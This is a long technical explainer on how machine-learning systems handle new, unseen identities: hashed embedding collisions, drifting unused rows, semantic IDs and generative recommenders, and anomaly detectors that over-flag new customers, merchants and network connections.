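Many companies reserve a fixed number of embedding-table rows, called buckets, for unseen identities and hash each new one into a bucket. If 28,140 new users arrive and there are 1,000 buckets, each new user shares an embedding with about 28 strangers on average. Most buckets will hold between 18 and 39 users, and the chance that a particular user has a bucket alone is 0.999^28,139, less than one in a trillion. The hash doesn't depend on what users like, so two people with opposite tastes are as likely to share a bucket as two with the same tastes.

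Other systems hash all identities into one large table, the known ones included. If M identities go into N rows at random, the share of identities with at least one companion is about

1 − e^(−M/N).

Zhao and colleagues hashed 150 million user IDs into tables of different sizes at Meta. With 200 million rows, they report a collision rate of 29.6%, almost exactly the rate expected from random placement if the first ID in each row doesn't count as a collision. If every ID in a shared row counts, the expected rate is 53%. Even with 500 million rows, more than three for every ID, about 26% of the IDs would share a row.

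A new ID has the same 53% chance of landing in an occupied row, with an embedding trained on another ID. Otherwise it gets a row that training has never used. Zhao and colleagues point out that when an item starts with an unrelated embedding, training has to undo that embedding before it can produce a useful one. Their method stores the assigned ID beside each row, searches nearby rows for a free one, and resets a row when its ID expires. With 200 million rows and a search of up to 256 places, it had no collisions. But the table is read-only once the model goes into use, so an ID that first appears then can't be assigned a row until later training.

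*JourneyFormer* (2026) describes an Airbnb model that combines several independently hashed table rows for each ID. The table has 16 million rows and a ratio of IDs to rows (M/N) of 0.625, which implies about 10 million IDs. If each ID used only one row, 46% of them would share it with another ID. With two rows per ID, the chance that a given ID shares its pair with any other is less than one in ten million. This solves the collision problem for known IDs, but a new ID still gets rows that training adjusted for other IDs or never adjusted, so its embedding is unique but uninformative.

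### Why unused rows drift together

People use the term *embedding collapse* for three different problems. In the first, many identities share a row, so their embeddings are equal. In the second, separate rows become nearly equal during training because no training example uses them. In the third, a whole table ends up using only a few of its dimensions, even if every row has plenty of training examples.

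Language models show how unused rows become nearly equal. To predict the next token, a model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, *h*. It also has an *output row* W_i for each token *i* in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two to get a score, z_i = W_i · h, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

The training loss is −log(p_t), where *t* is the *target*, the token that actually came next. It can be written as

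loss = −z_t + log Σ_k e^(z_k).

A small increase in z_i raises the second term at a rate of p_i. It lowers the first term at a rate of 1, but only if *i* is the target. So the loss changes at a rate of p_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Since z_i is W_i multiplied by *h*, the gradient for the row is (p_i − y_i)h. Training takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction:

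W_i ← W_i − η(p_i − y_i)h.

For the target, p_i − 1 is negative, so its row moves toward *h*. A token that is never the target has y_i = 0 at every step, so its row moves by −ηp_i *h* each time. All unused rows therefore move in the same direction, −*h*, and by about the same amount if the tokens have similar probabilities.

Suppose two unused rows start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0; it would be 1 if they pointed the same way. If the pushes add up to (−5, −5) for both, the rows become (−4, −5) and (−5, −4), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.98. The distance between them hasn't changed, but it is now small compared with the shift they share.

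*Weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then reduces the distance between the rows too. It also shrinks the part they share. That makes the unused tokens more probable, so the gradient pushes the rows back out along −h, but nothing restores the differences between them.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved a version of this result for ordinary gradient descent with weight decay:

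gap after a step ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × gap before it.

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, *r* is the greatest possible length of *h*, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives either unused token. The gap must shrink once r²p is less than λ, which happens when the model has learned to give unused tokens almost no probability. The proof doesn't cover AdamW, the optimiser that most language models use, so the researchers tested AdamW by holding 100 tokens out of training. The unused rows again became much more alike than the used ones, even without weight decay.

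Rare tokens receive the same push, with an occasional pull when they are the target. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and blocked parts of the gradient for the rarest 20% of tokens. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times lower when they blocked the push from contexts where a common token came next than when they blocked only the push from contexts where another rare token came next. This is good evidence that the push itself makes the model worse at predicting rare tokens.

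A model also has *input rows*, which it looks up when a token appears in the text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that a token that never appears in training gets no gradient in its input row. The row stays at its starting value or shrinks toward zero through weight decay. Shrinking a row doesn't change its direction, so unused input rows become short without starting to point the same way.

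Some models use the same embedding table for input and output. An unused token's input row then also receives all the training updates from the output side, so unused tokens are hard for the model to distinguish in its input.

Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences with small models trained on logic puzzles, such as "If A then B". An ordinary model failed when unseen tokens replaced the letters. Adding a mechanism for copying tokens from the question helped when one symbol was new, but not when all were. When the researchers froze the whole table at its random starting values, every model could handle new symbols to some degree. Random rows work better for this task than rows that have drifted together, because the model only has to tell the symbols apart.

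But nearly equal rows don't always cause failure. In one version of the experiment, the unused rows reached a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet models with the copying mechanism still did well unless they had trained on very few symbols.

Each of Google's Gemma 3 models uses one embedding table for both input and output, and includes 99 tokens deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the unused tokens' embeddings was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, with 27 billion, it was 0.24, compared with 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic puzzles, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. The similarity of the unused tokens' embeddings may explain the delay, but the model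 had also already been trained on the adjectives and letters. A comparison with new random embeddings would separate the two explanations.

The derivation applies to any softmax model with unused output rows. If a shop reserves rows for future products and includes them in the softmax during training, the model learns to give all of them low scores, so a new product assigned to one of those rows would start with a low score.

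### When a growing table uses few dimensions

Engineers can give each merchant a longer embedding, say 40 numbers instead of 5, so that the model can store more distinctions. Guo, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Embedding Collapse When Scaling Up Recommendation Models* that the extra dimensions went largely unused. This problem also affects merchants with thousands of payments.

They measured this with *information abundance*, the sum of a table's *singular values* divided by the largest. Singular values describe how strongly the table's rows extend along each of a set of independent directions. A table with singular values 10, 10, 10 and 10 scores 4, and one with 10, 1, 1 and 1 scores only 1.3. On Criteo, a public dataset of advertising clicks, increasing the embedding size from 5 to 40 raised the average score only from 3.29 to 6.64. A shortage of data didn't cause the low score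 at size 40, because a model trained on 1% of the data scored higher, at 13.30.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to how these models multiply embeddings from different columns. In a simple version, the gradient for a merchant's embedding is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the other columns in the same record. If one of those columns is card type, with three possible values, its embeddings span at most three dimensions, so whatever the merchant's embedding learns from card type is confined to those dimensions. The researchers confirmed the effect on artificial data, where training against a column with few values produced a table with low information abundance.

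A model without the multiplication step used more dimensions, but its predictions got worse as the embeddings grew because it fitted noise in the training data. Guo and colleagues had more success with several sets of embeddings, each with its own multiplication step. Information abundance at size 40 rose to 7.64, and accuracy improved as the models grew. Tencent used the method for advertising in WeChat and reported a 3.9% rise in the value of sales.

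Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering*, tested four models on ten datasets and found that longer embeddings often kept improving the results. They attributed the exceptions to noisy data, such as accidental clicks. By dropping training examples that the model fitted badly, they could extend embeddings to 32,768 numbers without a significant risk of collapse. But their models use only user and item IDs, so they have no columns with few distinct values, such as card type, to confine the embeddings.

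In *Expand More, Shrink Less*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that the problem persists in RankMixer, a newer design that does combine many columns. Some of its layers spread the information over more dimensions, and the layers after them compress it again. Li and colleagues score a table by dividing the sum of the *squared* singular values by the largest square, while *OCP* (2026) uses a measure based on entropy, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. For example, a table with singular values 10, 5 and 5 scores 2 on Guo and colleagues' measure and 1.5 on Li and colleagues'.

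## What happens to new users and items in recommender systems?

A recommender system picks a few items out of thousands or millions to show each user. The simplest models score each item by the *dot product* of the user's and the item's embeddings (each number in one is multiplied by the matching number in the other, and the results are added) and show the user the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a video service has two users and three videos, and the two numbers in each embedding stand for opera and football. (Real embeddings are longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) The table gives every score, including those of two new users and a new video whose embeddings the software had to fill in:

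| | Opera video (3, 0) | Football video (0, 3) | News clip (2, 2) | New video, mean vector (1.67, 1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera fan (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Football fan (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3.3 |
| New user, mean vector (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| New user, zero vector (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As before, the zero vector leads to random picks, and the mean vector gives everyone the same list. The news clip comes first on that list, although it is neither fan's favourite.

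The new video is worse off than the new user. If it gets the mean item vector, its score for each user is the average of that user's scores for the known videos, so it ranks third of four for both fans. On a service with 80,000 videos and 20 places on the list, an average score is far too low to get a place. A zero vector doesn't help either, because the new video then ranks below every video with a positive score. If nobody sees the video, nobody clicks on it, and the next round of training has no data to learn a better embedding from. New users avoid this problem more easily, because the service always shows them something and can learn from what they click.

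### Borrowing from similar users

Shiao and colleagues, most of them at Snap, published a broad comparison of substitute embeddings in 2024. They used Yelp business reviews, LastFM listening records, purchases from the clothing retailer H&M, and five days of activity on a large social platform. They split each dataset at a date chosen so that about 20% of users and items would first appear after it. By their counts, the three public datasets had one unseen user or item for every five known ones, or 17% of the total, compared with 9% in the platform data. The mix of new users and items also varied, with 28,140 users and 13,078 businesses on Yelp but only 342 users and 17,190 artists on LastFM.

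Their tables compare ten ways to fill in a missing embedding. Four need no training: the zero vector, the mean vector, a fixed random vector, and the average embedding of the known users with the most similar features (such as country or age). The trained methods include random buckets, which are the shared rows that many companies already use and the default in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. *Deep hash embedding* feeds many hashes of the ID into a neural network, which outputs an embedding. One variant adds the user's features to the hashes, and another network uses the features alone.

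The remaining two methods use *locality-sensitive hashing* (LSH), which turns features into a string of zeros and ones so that similar users tend to get similar strings. The software picks a set of random directions once and reuses them for every user. Each digit corresponds to one direction, and is 1 if the user's features point roughly that way and 0 if they point away from it.

Suppose one new user gets the string 10110 and a similar user gets 10111. *Single LSH* treats each string as a binary row number, so the users get rows 22 and 23, which training adjusts separately. *Mean LSH* averages the rows that match the positions of the 1s. The first user gets the average of rows 1, 3 and 4, and the second gets the average of rows 1, 3, 4 and 5, so their embeddings stay close.

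The trained methods need unseen users and items to learn from, but the training data contain none, so Shiao and colleagues made synthetic ones. They copied known users and items along with their interactions, hid some of the features, and treated the copies as unseen. In each round, they first trained the model on the original data as usual, then froze the main embedding table and trained only the substitute method on the copies. This left the results for known users and items unchanged. The same procedure could train an ordinary unknown row.

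In their main test, Shiao and colleagues used three ranking models (DCN-V2, Wide & Deep and xDeepFM) that combine IDs with other features. They measured AUC for new users as a percentage, which is the same measure as the ROC area in Au's experiments. Mean LSH beat random buckets by 3.74% on average, and single LSH beat them by 2.58%. For xDeepFM on Yelp, mean LSH scored 82.48 and random buckets scored 76.04.

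The gains vary widely across the nine combinations of model and dataset. Three combinations account for about 70% of the total gain, while in two others, mean LSH and random buckets were within 0.3% of each other. The tables cover only new users, so they can't show whether the method gets new items recommended.

Random buckets were a weak baseline, since the zero vector, which needs no training, matched or outscored them in seven of the nine combinations. When a model has other features to use, a meaningless embedding can be worse than none. Deep hash embedding did worse than the zero vector in seven of the nine combinations, and for xDeepFM on LastFM it scored 59.74 against the zero vector's 84.75. Shiao and colleagues suggest that the hashes add noise, because two users with different IDs get completely different inputs even if they are otherwise alike. But deep hash embedding had the best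 score of any method for xDeepFM on H&M, so a team would have to test it on its own data.

### Why the average user is hard to beat

Shiao and colleagues also tested two models that use only IDs. One of them, BPR, learns to score items a user chose above random other items. The measure here was NDCG@20, which gives credit for each correct item among the first 20 and more credit for higher places. These are BPR's scores for new users:

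| Embedding for a new user | Yelp | LastFM | H&M | Social platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Fixed random | 4.05 | 15.09 | 2.80 | 0.94 |
| Random buckets | 9.33 | 41.78 | 6.02 | 1.38 |
| Similar known users | 6.95 | 45.69 | 5.23 | 6.00 |
| Mean LSH | 9.49 | 47.85 | 6.16 | 2.02 |
| Mean | 9.40 | 48.38 | 6.15 | 3.74 |

On the public datasets, giving everyone the same list did about as well as any other method. Most new LastFM users will go on to play at least one artist from a list of 20 popular ones. NDCG counts those hits even when every user gets the same list, so a model can score highly without having learned anything about the individual.

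The random buckets support this explanation. They contain no information about the new user, but on Yelp and H&M they came within about 2% of mean LSH. A bucket trained on a random mixture of users probably comes to represent the average user, so most of the trained methods' success here could also come from popularity. Comparing each method with a plain list of bestsellers would show how much it adds beyond popularity.

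The mean vector did much worse in DirectAU, the other ID-only model, scoring 0.12 on LastFM. DirectAU trains embeddings to spread out evenly, so their average probably points in no useful direction.

On the social platform, averaging the embeddings of similar known users beat using the mean vector, 6.00 to 3.74. That dataset has 229 features per user, compared with 21 for Yelp and 7 for H&M, so the software had much more information for finding similar users. Shiao and colleagues recommend mean LSH where features are available and the mean vector where they are not. The platform result suggests also trying the average of similar users when the features are rich, though it comes from one model on one dataset.

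### Building an item's code from its content

Systems use these substitutes only when an ID has no row. Several platforms have instead replaced or supplemented the ID with a *semantic ID*, a short sequence of codes computed from an item's text, images or video, so a new item can have one before anyone has clicked on it.

A content model first turns the item into a list of numbers, say (5, 3). The software then finds the closest match in a *codebook*, a numbered list of vectors. If that is vector 17, with the value (4, 4), the first code is 17 and the remainder is (1, −1). The software then finds the closest match to the remainder in a second codebook, and so on. The early codes capture the broad subject, and later ones add detail.

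Zheng and colleagues at Meta gave each ad three codes, each with 2,048 possible values. The first code might stand for food, the first two together for pizza, and all three for pizza ads in English. The model keeps an embedding for each of these prefixes and adds the three together, so a new pizza ad starts with values already trained on earlier pizza ads. This reduced the training error by 0.141%, compared with 0.028% when the model used one embedding for the whole three-part code.

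Zheng and colleagues trained a simplified version of Meta's ad-ranking model on four days of data and tested it on the next six hours. For ads that first appeared in the test, semantic IDs reduced the error by 0.41% compared with random hashing, and by 0.33% compared with a separate row for each ad. Over all ads, the reduction compared with hashing was only 0.05%, though Meta treats an offline change above 0.02% as significant. In live use, across several ranking models, semantic IDs improved the company's main online measure by 0.15%.

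*Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) reported that these codes could replace random video IDs in a YouTube ranking model and improve its results on new and rarely watched videos, without lowering overall quality. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later YouTube model for ranking videos on the homepage. Engineers removed all of its video-ID embeddings, and its overall results stayed level in a live test. Click-through rates rose by 1.11% on the seven-day freshness measure, 0.85% on the one-day measure and 0.59% on the three-hour measure.

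The gains from the codes are small, and the smallest is on the three-hour measure, where a lack of history should matter most. These figures don't support Li, Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the codes eliminate the delay before new videos can compete.

They also used the codes to reconstruct an approximation of each video's original content vector. Adding these reconstructions to homepage ranking raised satisfied engagement by 0.28% among new users and by 0.22% on the homepage as a whole. Given the margin of error, the gain for new users could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.56%, so it is unclear whether they gained more than users overall.

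### When an exact copy of an ad gets a different score

Meta's engineers have documented a problem with random IDs. When an advertiser makes an exact copy of an ad, the copy gets a new ID. Hashing maps the two IDs to different embeddings, so the model can predict different results for identical ads, which leads the system to deliver them differently. Zheng and colleagues say this makes the system worse at reaching the right audience, and they link stable predictions to advertisers' trust.

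They measured the difference between two predictions, p₁ and p₂, as a share of their average:

relative difference = 2(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂).

If the model predicts a 1.2% chance of a click for the original and 0.8% for the copy, the relative difference is 40%. Exact copies have the same content, so they will often share all or at least the beginning of a semantic ID. In a live experiment, adding six semantic-ID features to the production model reduced the average difference by 43%. The production model also has many other inputs.

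Sharing embeddings helps only if similar ads attract similar users. To check this, Zheng and colleagues sometimes replaced a recommended ad with another whose semantic ID began with the same codes. The more codes the two ads shared, the fewer clicks the swap lost.

Public accounts of harm like this are rare. Platforms usually publish the percentage improvement from a new method, so outsiders can only infer that new users or items were doing worse before. The engineers who publish these results work for the companies that run the systems, and those companies have little reason to publish live tests that failed.

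### Can a recommender generate an item it has never seen?

A *generative recommender* generates the semantic ID of the next item one code at a time, much as a language model generates text, instead of scoring every item in the catalogue. This seems well suited to new items, since a new pizza video may need only codes that the model was already trained on. YouTube has launched such a system, which *PLUM* (2025) describes as its first neural model built without large embedding tables.

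The difficulty comes from how the model picks candidates, because an item's probability is the product of its codes' probabilities. Suppose the model gives "food" a 30% chance, "pizza" after it a 20% chance, and the last code of a known pizza video a 40% chance. That video's probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 2.4%. A new pizza video might end in code 7, which never followed "food, pizza" in training. Every training example that began with those two codes made code 7 less likely in that position. If code 7 has a 0.1% chance, the new video's probability is 0.006%.

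The model keeps only the most probable candidates at each step, a procedure called *beam search*, so the new video drops out at the last code. Yang, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Generative and Dense Retrieval for Sequential Recommendation*, found this pattern in TIGER, an early and widely copied generative recommender. The correct new item's probability fell below the cut-off for the list. TIGER retrieved none of the new items on three of their four datasets and 0.2% on the fourth.

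Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got much the same result from a stricter test in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* They split seven datasets by date, so that 25% to 95% of the items to be predicted were new. When the target was a known item, TIGER's top 20 included a correct answer in 1.3% to 75.9% of cases, depending on the dataset. For new items, the figure never exceeded 0.32%. SASRec, which scores items directly, also did badly on new items in most datasets, but it reached 5.7% on one where TIGER found none.

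The few new items that TIGER found mostly had codes, and beginnings of codes, that were familiar from training. *GenRecEdit* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models often get a new item's first code right and then get the rest wrong. For example, when a user wants a pizza video, the model may start with the right code but complete it with the codes of a pizza video from its training data.

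Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, reproduced eight generative recommenders on three datasets. The table shows how often four of them included the right toy among ten recommendations on Amazon:

| Method | What it generates | Known users and items | New users | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RID | A random number | 5.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| TIGER | A semantic ID | 7.1% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
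| OneRec | A semantic ID | 8.0% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| TID | The item's title | 4.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

New users were a much smaller problem than new items, partly because the test gave each new user one to ten past interactions. Using titles worked best for new items, since the underlying language model had already been trained on the words. But different toys often have similar titles, which may be why this method did worse on known toys. The test had only 133 new toys, though the pattern was similar for videos and computer games.

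Making TIGER's language model larger helped a little but left most of the gap. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good recommendations, slightly lowered the results for new toys, from 0.31% to 0.29% for TIGER. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but it gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to solve the problem.

### Getting new items onto the list

The TIGER paper proposes reserving a fixed share of the recommendation list for new items. Yang and colleagues object that an operator may not know the right share in advance. Their system, LIGER, generates 20 candidates, adds every new item, and ranks the combined list by how well each item's text matches the user's history. It put the correct new item in its top ten 10.1% of the time for beauty products and 13.1% for toys, compared with zero for TIGER in both categories.

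LIGER did better on new items than on known ones in three of the four datasets. One likely reason is that a new item skips the first stage and competes with only 20 known items plus the other new ones. The method relies on there being few new items. In a catalogue like Meta's, where half the ads can change within a week, adding every new ad to the candidates would undo much of the saving in computation.

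*Inductive Generative Recommendation via Retrieval-based Speculation* (2024) introduces SpecGR, in which a second model proposes items, including new ones, and the generative model checks them. Shen and colleagues instead change the generative model by adapting *model editing*, a technique for inserting facts into a language model by altering a few of its weights.

Their method, GenRecEdit, first finds known items whose descriptions resemble the new one. It takes what real users did before choosing those items and pretends that they chose the new item next. For each position in the code, it then picks one layer of the network and looks for weights W that minimise

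λ‖WK₀ − Z₀‖² + ‖WK₁ − Z₁‖².

K₀ holds the layer's inputs for the original training data, and Z₀ holds the outputs the layer already gives for them. K₁ holds the inputs for the new items, and Z₁ holds the outputs that would produce the right codes. A larger λ preserves the old behaviour more strongly. When the model generates a code, only the edit for that code's position is active.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on Amazon phones and accessories, where new items made up 75.5% of the test. The scores are NDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

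| Method | New items | Known items | Change for known items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, unchanged | 0.0014 | 0.0108 | – |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.0033 | 0.0080 | −25.9% |
| Further training on new items only | 0.0041 | 0.0014 | −87.0% |
| SpecGR | 0.0018 | 0.0067 | −38.0% |
| GenRecEdit | 0.0052 | 0.0101 | −6.5% |

GenRecEdit had the best score for new items, did the least damage to known ones and took about 9.5% as long as retraining, but SpecGR found more new items when the list had 50 places. All the scores are low, and GenRecEdit had the right new item in its top ten less than 1% of the time. Both kinds of retraining used the invented histories, so the experiment doesn't show how GenRecEdit compares with retraining on real clicks.

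Large platforms often restrict what the model can generate. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unrestricted model readily produces codes for videos that are too old, and can use up its whole output on items the service doesn't want. Engineers at Google arranged the codes of 20 million fresh YouTube videos in a tree and blocked every code outside it. In the earlier example, this removes the known pizza video, so the new one competes only with other fresh videos. Views of videos up to seven days old rose by 5.1%. An ordinary version of the tree had doubled the model's running time, but theirs added only 0.25%.

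Other platforms use a separate process to recommend new items. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a system at the short-video service Kwai in Brazil that has a dedicated generator for new items and a quota for its results. In a seven-day test, Kwai's cold-start measure rose by 2.09% and time spent per device by 0.37%. The test also introduced generators for watch time and sharing, which may explain the increase in time spent.

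A large percentage increase in exposure can reflect a small starting share. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports that a new search index increased the share of recommended videos less than six hours old by 221%, but the share less than a day old by only 10%. Unless the share of videos between six hours and a day old fell, the newest videos must have started as less than 5% of the recommended videos under a day old.

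Semantic IDs also need maintenance, because a model trained on one set of codes will misread an item whose codes have changed. Alibaba's shopping service Tmall adds codes for new products every day, leaves existing products' codes alone and updates the model every week. *Don't Rewrite the SID Map* (2026) compares this approach with a two-month-old model that received new codes but no further training. Over three weeks, the weekly updates raised sales value by 1.16%.

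Most of these live tests divide only the users into two groups, which can hide the long-term effect on new items. If a new product sells well in the test group, its sales record can also lift it in the control group. To avoid this, engineers at Taobao, another Alibaba service, also divided the products and matched each group of products to its own group of users. *Towards Sustainable Growth* (2026) reports that a dedicated channel for new products raised their sales value by 5.39% in the ordinary test. In the test that also divided products, a measure of longer-term growth rose by 20.0%.

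## Why are new customers, merchants and devices flagged as suspicious?

Fraud and security systems often flag new identities too readily, whereas recommender systems tend to leave new items out. A *spurious flag* is an alarm raised because an identity is new, when nothing harmful is happening.

Many of these alarms come from *anomaly detectors*, which learn what is usual and give high scores to whatever is rare. Banks and security teams like them because the detectors don't need past examples of fraud. But rare things are often harmless, and a new customer, merchant or device can score high just because it has no records.

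### How rarity turns into suspicion

A simple detector estimates how probable each merchant is by counting its past payments. A plain count would give an unseen merchant a probability of zero, so engineers usually *smooth* the counts by adding a small number α to each:

P(merchant) = (n + α) / (N + αK).

Here *n* is the merchant's number of payments, *N* is the number of payments in the file, and *K* is the number of values the column can take. The detector calculates a *surprise* score, −log₂ P, which rises by one each time the probability P halves. For an unseen merchant, *n* is 0 and the probability is α / (N + αK). Any merchant with at least one payment has a higher probability, so an unseen merchant always gets the highest surprise score.

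The table applies this to the four merchants from the earlier examples, with α = 1 and K = 5 (the four merchants plus one value for anything new):

| Merchant | Payments | Fraud rate | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8801 | 400 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| 8802 | 300 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 8803 | 200 | 8% | 2.3 |
| 8804 | 100 | 12% | 3.3 |
| 8842 | 0 | Unknown | 10.0 |

Merchant 8842, which is new, scores three times as high as 8804, the merchant with the highest fraud rate, and it would get the same score whether it was a bakery or a betting site. Its score would also rise with the number of payments in the file, to about 20 with a million payments, so collecting more data about other merchants makes a new one look more suspicious.

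α is usually far too small, which is part of the problem. In the earlier file of a million payments, the Good-Turing estimate was that 3% of payments would come from unseen merchants. A probability of 3% gives a surprise of only 5.1. The smoothed model assigns a probability of about one in a million, which is 30,000 times too low.

Detectors usually combine several columns, and those that treat the columns as independent add up their surprise scores. In the small file, suppose the new merchant, 8842, takes a payment of a size that half of all payments share. The payment scores 10 for the merchant plus 1 for the size, for a total of 11. A payment at 8804 of a size that occurs once in a hundred payments scores 3.3 plus 6.6, or about 10. The detector therefore ranks an ordinary payment at a new merchant as more suspicious than an unusual payment at the merchant with the highest fraud rate.

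Some systems use a "first time seen" rule instead of a calculation. The rule is designed to flag every unseen identity, so it raises an alert the first time a customer uses a device or a user logs in to a computer.

An *isolation forest* cuts the data at random thresholds until each record is alone. Its score is

score = 2^(−h/c),

where *h* is the average number of cuts that it takes to isolate the record, and *c* is the average for a dataset of that size. Records that need few cuts score close to 1. Suppose a sample contains one account that is a month old and many others that are between 60 and 120 months old. A random cut on age falls somewhere between 1 and 120 months, and it isolates the new account at once if it falls below 60. That happens about half the time. An account in the middle of the range needs many more cuts.

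The effect depends on how the software represents a new identity. If each known merchant has its own one-hot column, a payment to merchant 8842 has a zero in all of them. A cut on any of these columns separates one known merchant's payments from the rest, and payments to 8842 always stay with the rest. On those columns, they look more ordinary than payments to any known merchant. The same isolation forest could therefore flag too many new customers, because of their account age, and too few new merchants.

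An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. The difference between the original and the rebuilt record is the anomaly score. The network learns to rebuild only the merchants in its training data, so it usually rebuilds a new one badly, and a payment to that merchant can get a high score even if the amount, time and country are normal.

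### How often new connections are harmless

Some of the best public evidence comes from computer networks, where organisations log every login and sometimes hire a *red team* to attack them as a test. An intruder who controls one computer usually tries to reach others, which security teams call *lateral movement*. This often creates connections the network has never had, so an alert for new connections seems a natural defence.

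In *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020) examined login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They compared which users connected to which computers in the first 56 days and in the next three and a half weeks. Of the 76,240 pairs of user and destination computer in the later period, 11,418 (15%) had not appeared in the first 56 days. Among pairs of user and starting computer, 24% were new. A red team was active at the time, but the researchers attribute many of the new pairs to normal work and say that analysts could not act on so many alerts.

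Only 3,401 of the new pairs of user and destination, or 30%, involved a user or computer that had not been seen before. The rest were familiar users connecting to familiar computers for the first time. A detector that flags new pairs will therefore raise many more alarms than one that flags only new users or computers.

In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) found the same problem at the file-storage company Dropbox. They collected 15 months of internal logins and removed the routine ones, such as printing jobs and automatic file copying, which left about 3.5 million. Alerting on every connection absent from recent history would have produced more than 24,000 alerts. The real data contained one red-team attack. They also describe an earlier detector, tested elsewhere, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.3%, which on a large network meant more than 500 false alarms a day.

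Ho and colleagues' own system, Hopper, looks for a sequence of logins in which someone switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine that their own credentials could not open. It uses anomaly scores only when the logs leave it unclear who made a login. The researchers tested Hopper on the real attack and 326 attacks they had simulated themselves. It detected 309 of the 327 and raised fewer than nine false alarms a day on real logins.

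Powell (2019), in *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies*, studied 78 administrators and other users with wide access, who routinely log in to new machines as part of their jobs. Powell writes that "novelty does not imply malice." The method describes each computer by its place in the user's logins that day, including how many connections lead in and out, and ignores its name. It then compresses and rebuilds that description, much as an autoencoder does. A new computer gets a low anomaly score if its place in the logins is familiar.

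On average, the better version flagged about 2% of the harmless new computers and detected at least 96% of simulated attacks. A "first time seen" rule would have flagged all the harmless ones. Anomaly detection can therefore handle new identities if it scores their behaviour without using their names.

Another approach accounts for how often each computer normally receives new connections. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) estimates this rate for every computer from one day of logins and uses it to score later connections. A new connection to a machine that almost never receives them is therefore scored as much more suspicious than one to a busy file server.

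Sanna Passino and colleagues instead use what the organisation already knows about a new user, such as job title and location. Their model estimates the probability that a user connects to a computer as

P(connection) = 1 − e^(−(a · b + s)).

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers learned for the user and the computer, and *s* adjusts for their known attributes, such as when a manager connects to a computer in a research lab. A new user has no learned list, so the model uses the average of all known users' lists, and only *s* reflects anything specific to the new user.

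The researchers tested how well this ranked new users' real connections above connections that never happened. For the computers users connected from, the attributes raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.93. For the computers they connected to, the AUC rose only from 0.97 to 0.98, because most users connect to the same few popular servers and the average user's behavior already predicted a new user's well. A bank could do something similar with a new customer's line of business or region.

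Published false-alarm rates can also be too optimistic. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) reviews how researchers prepare the data for testing these detectors. One team had deleted the records of randomly chosen users whom the red team never compromised, and another had kept only compromised users. Removing harmless users also removes any false alarms they would have triggered. A real security team can't filter users this way, because it doesn't know in advance which accounts are compromised.

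### How much evidence is newness?

New accounts may well be riskier than old ones and still be overwhelmingly honest. Suppose that 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, and that new accounts make 60% of the fraudulent payments but only 20% of the honest ones. These are invented numbers. For a million payments they give:

| | New accounts | Established accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
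| Honest payments | 199,600 | 798,400 | 998,000 |
| Share fraudulent | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The calculation for new accounts is

P(fraud | new) = (0.002 × 0.6) / (0.002 × 0.6 + 0.998 × 0.2) ≈ 0.6%.

A payment from a new account is three times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment, and six times as likely as one from an established account. Account age is therefore useful evidence, but if the bank flagged every payment from a new account, 99.4% of the flags would be false.

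*ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff can need up to twenty minutes to review one alert about deposited cheques. At that pace, checking all 200,800 flags in the example would take about 67,000 hours, or more than 30 people working for a year. Refusing the flagged payments would stop 60% of the fraud but also turn away a fifth of the honest business.

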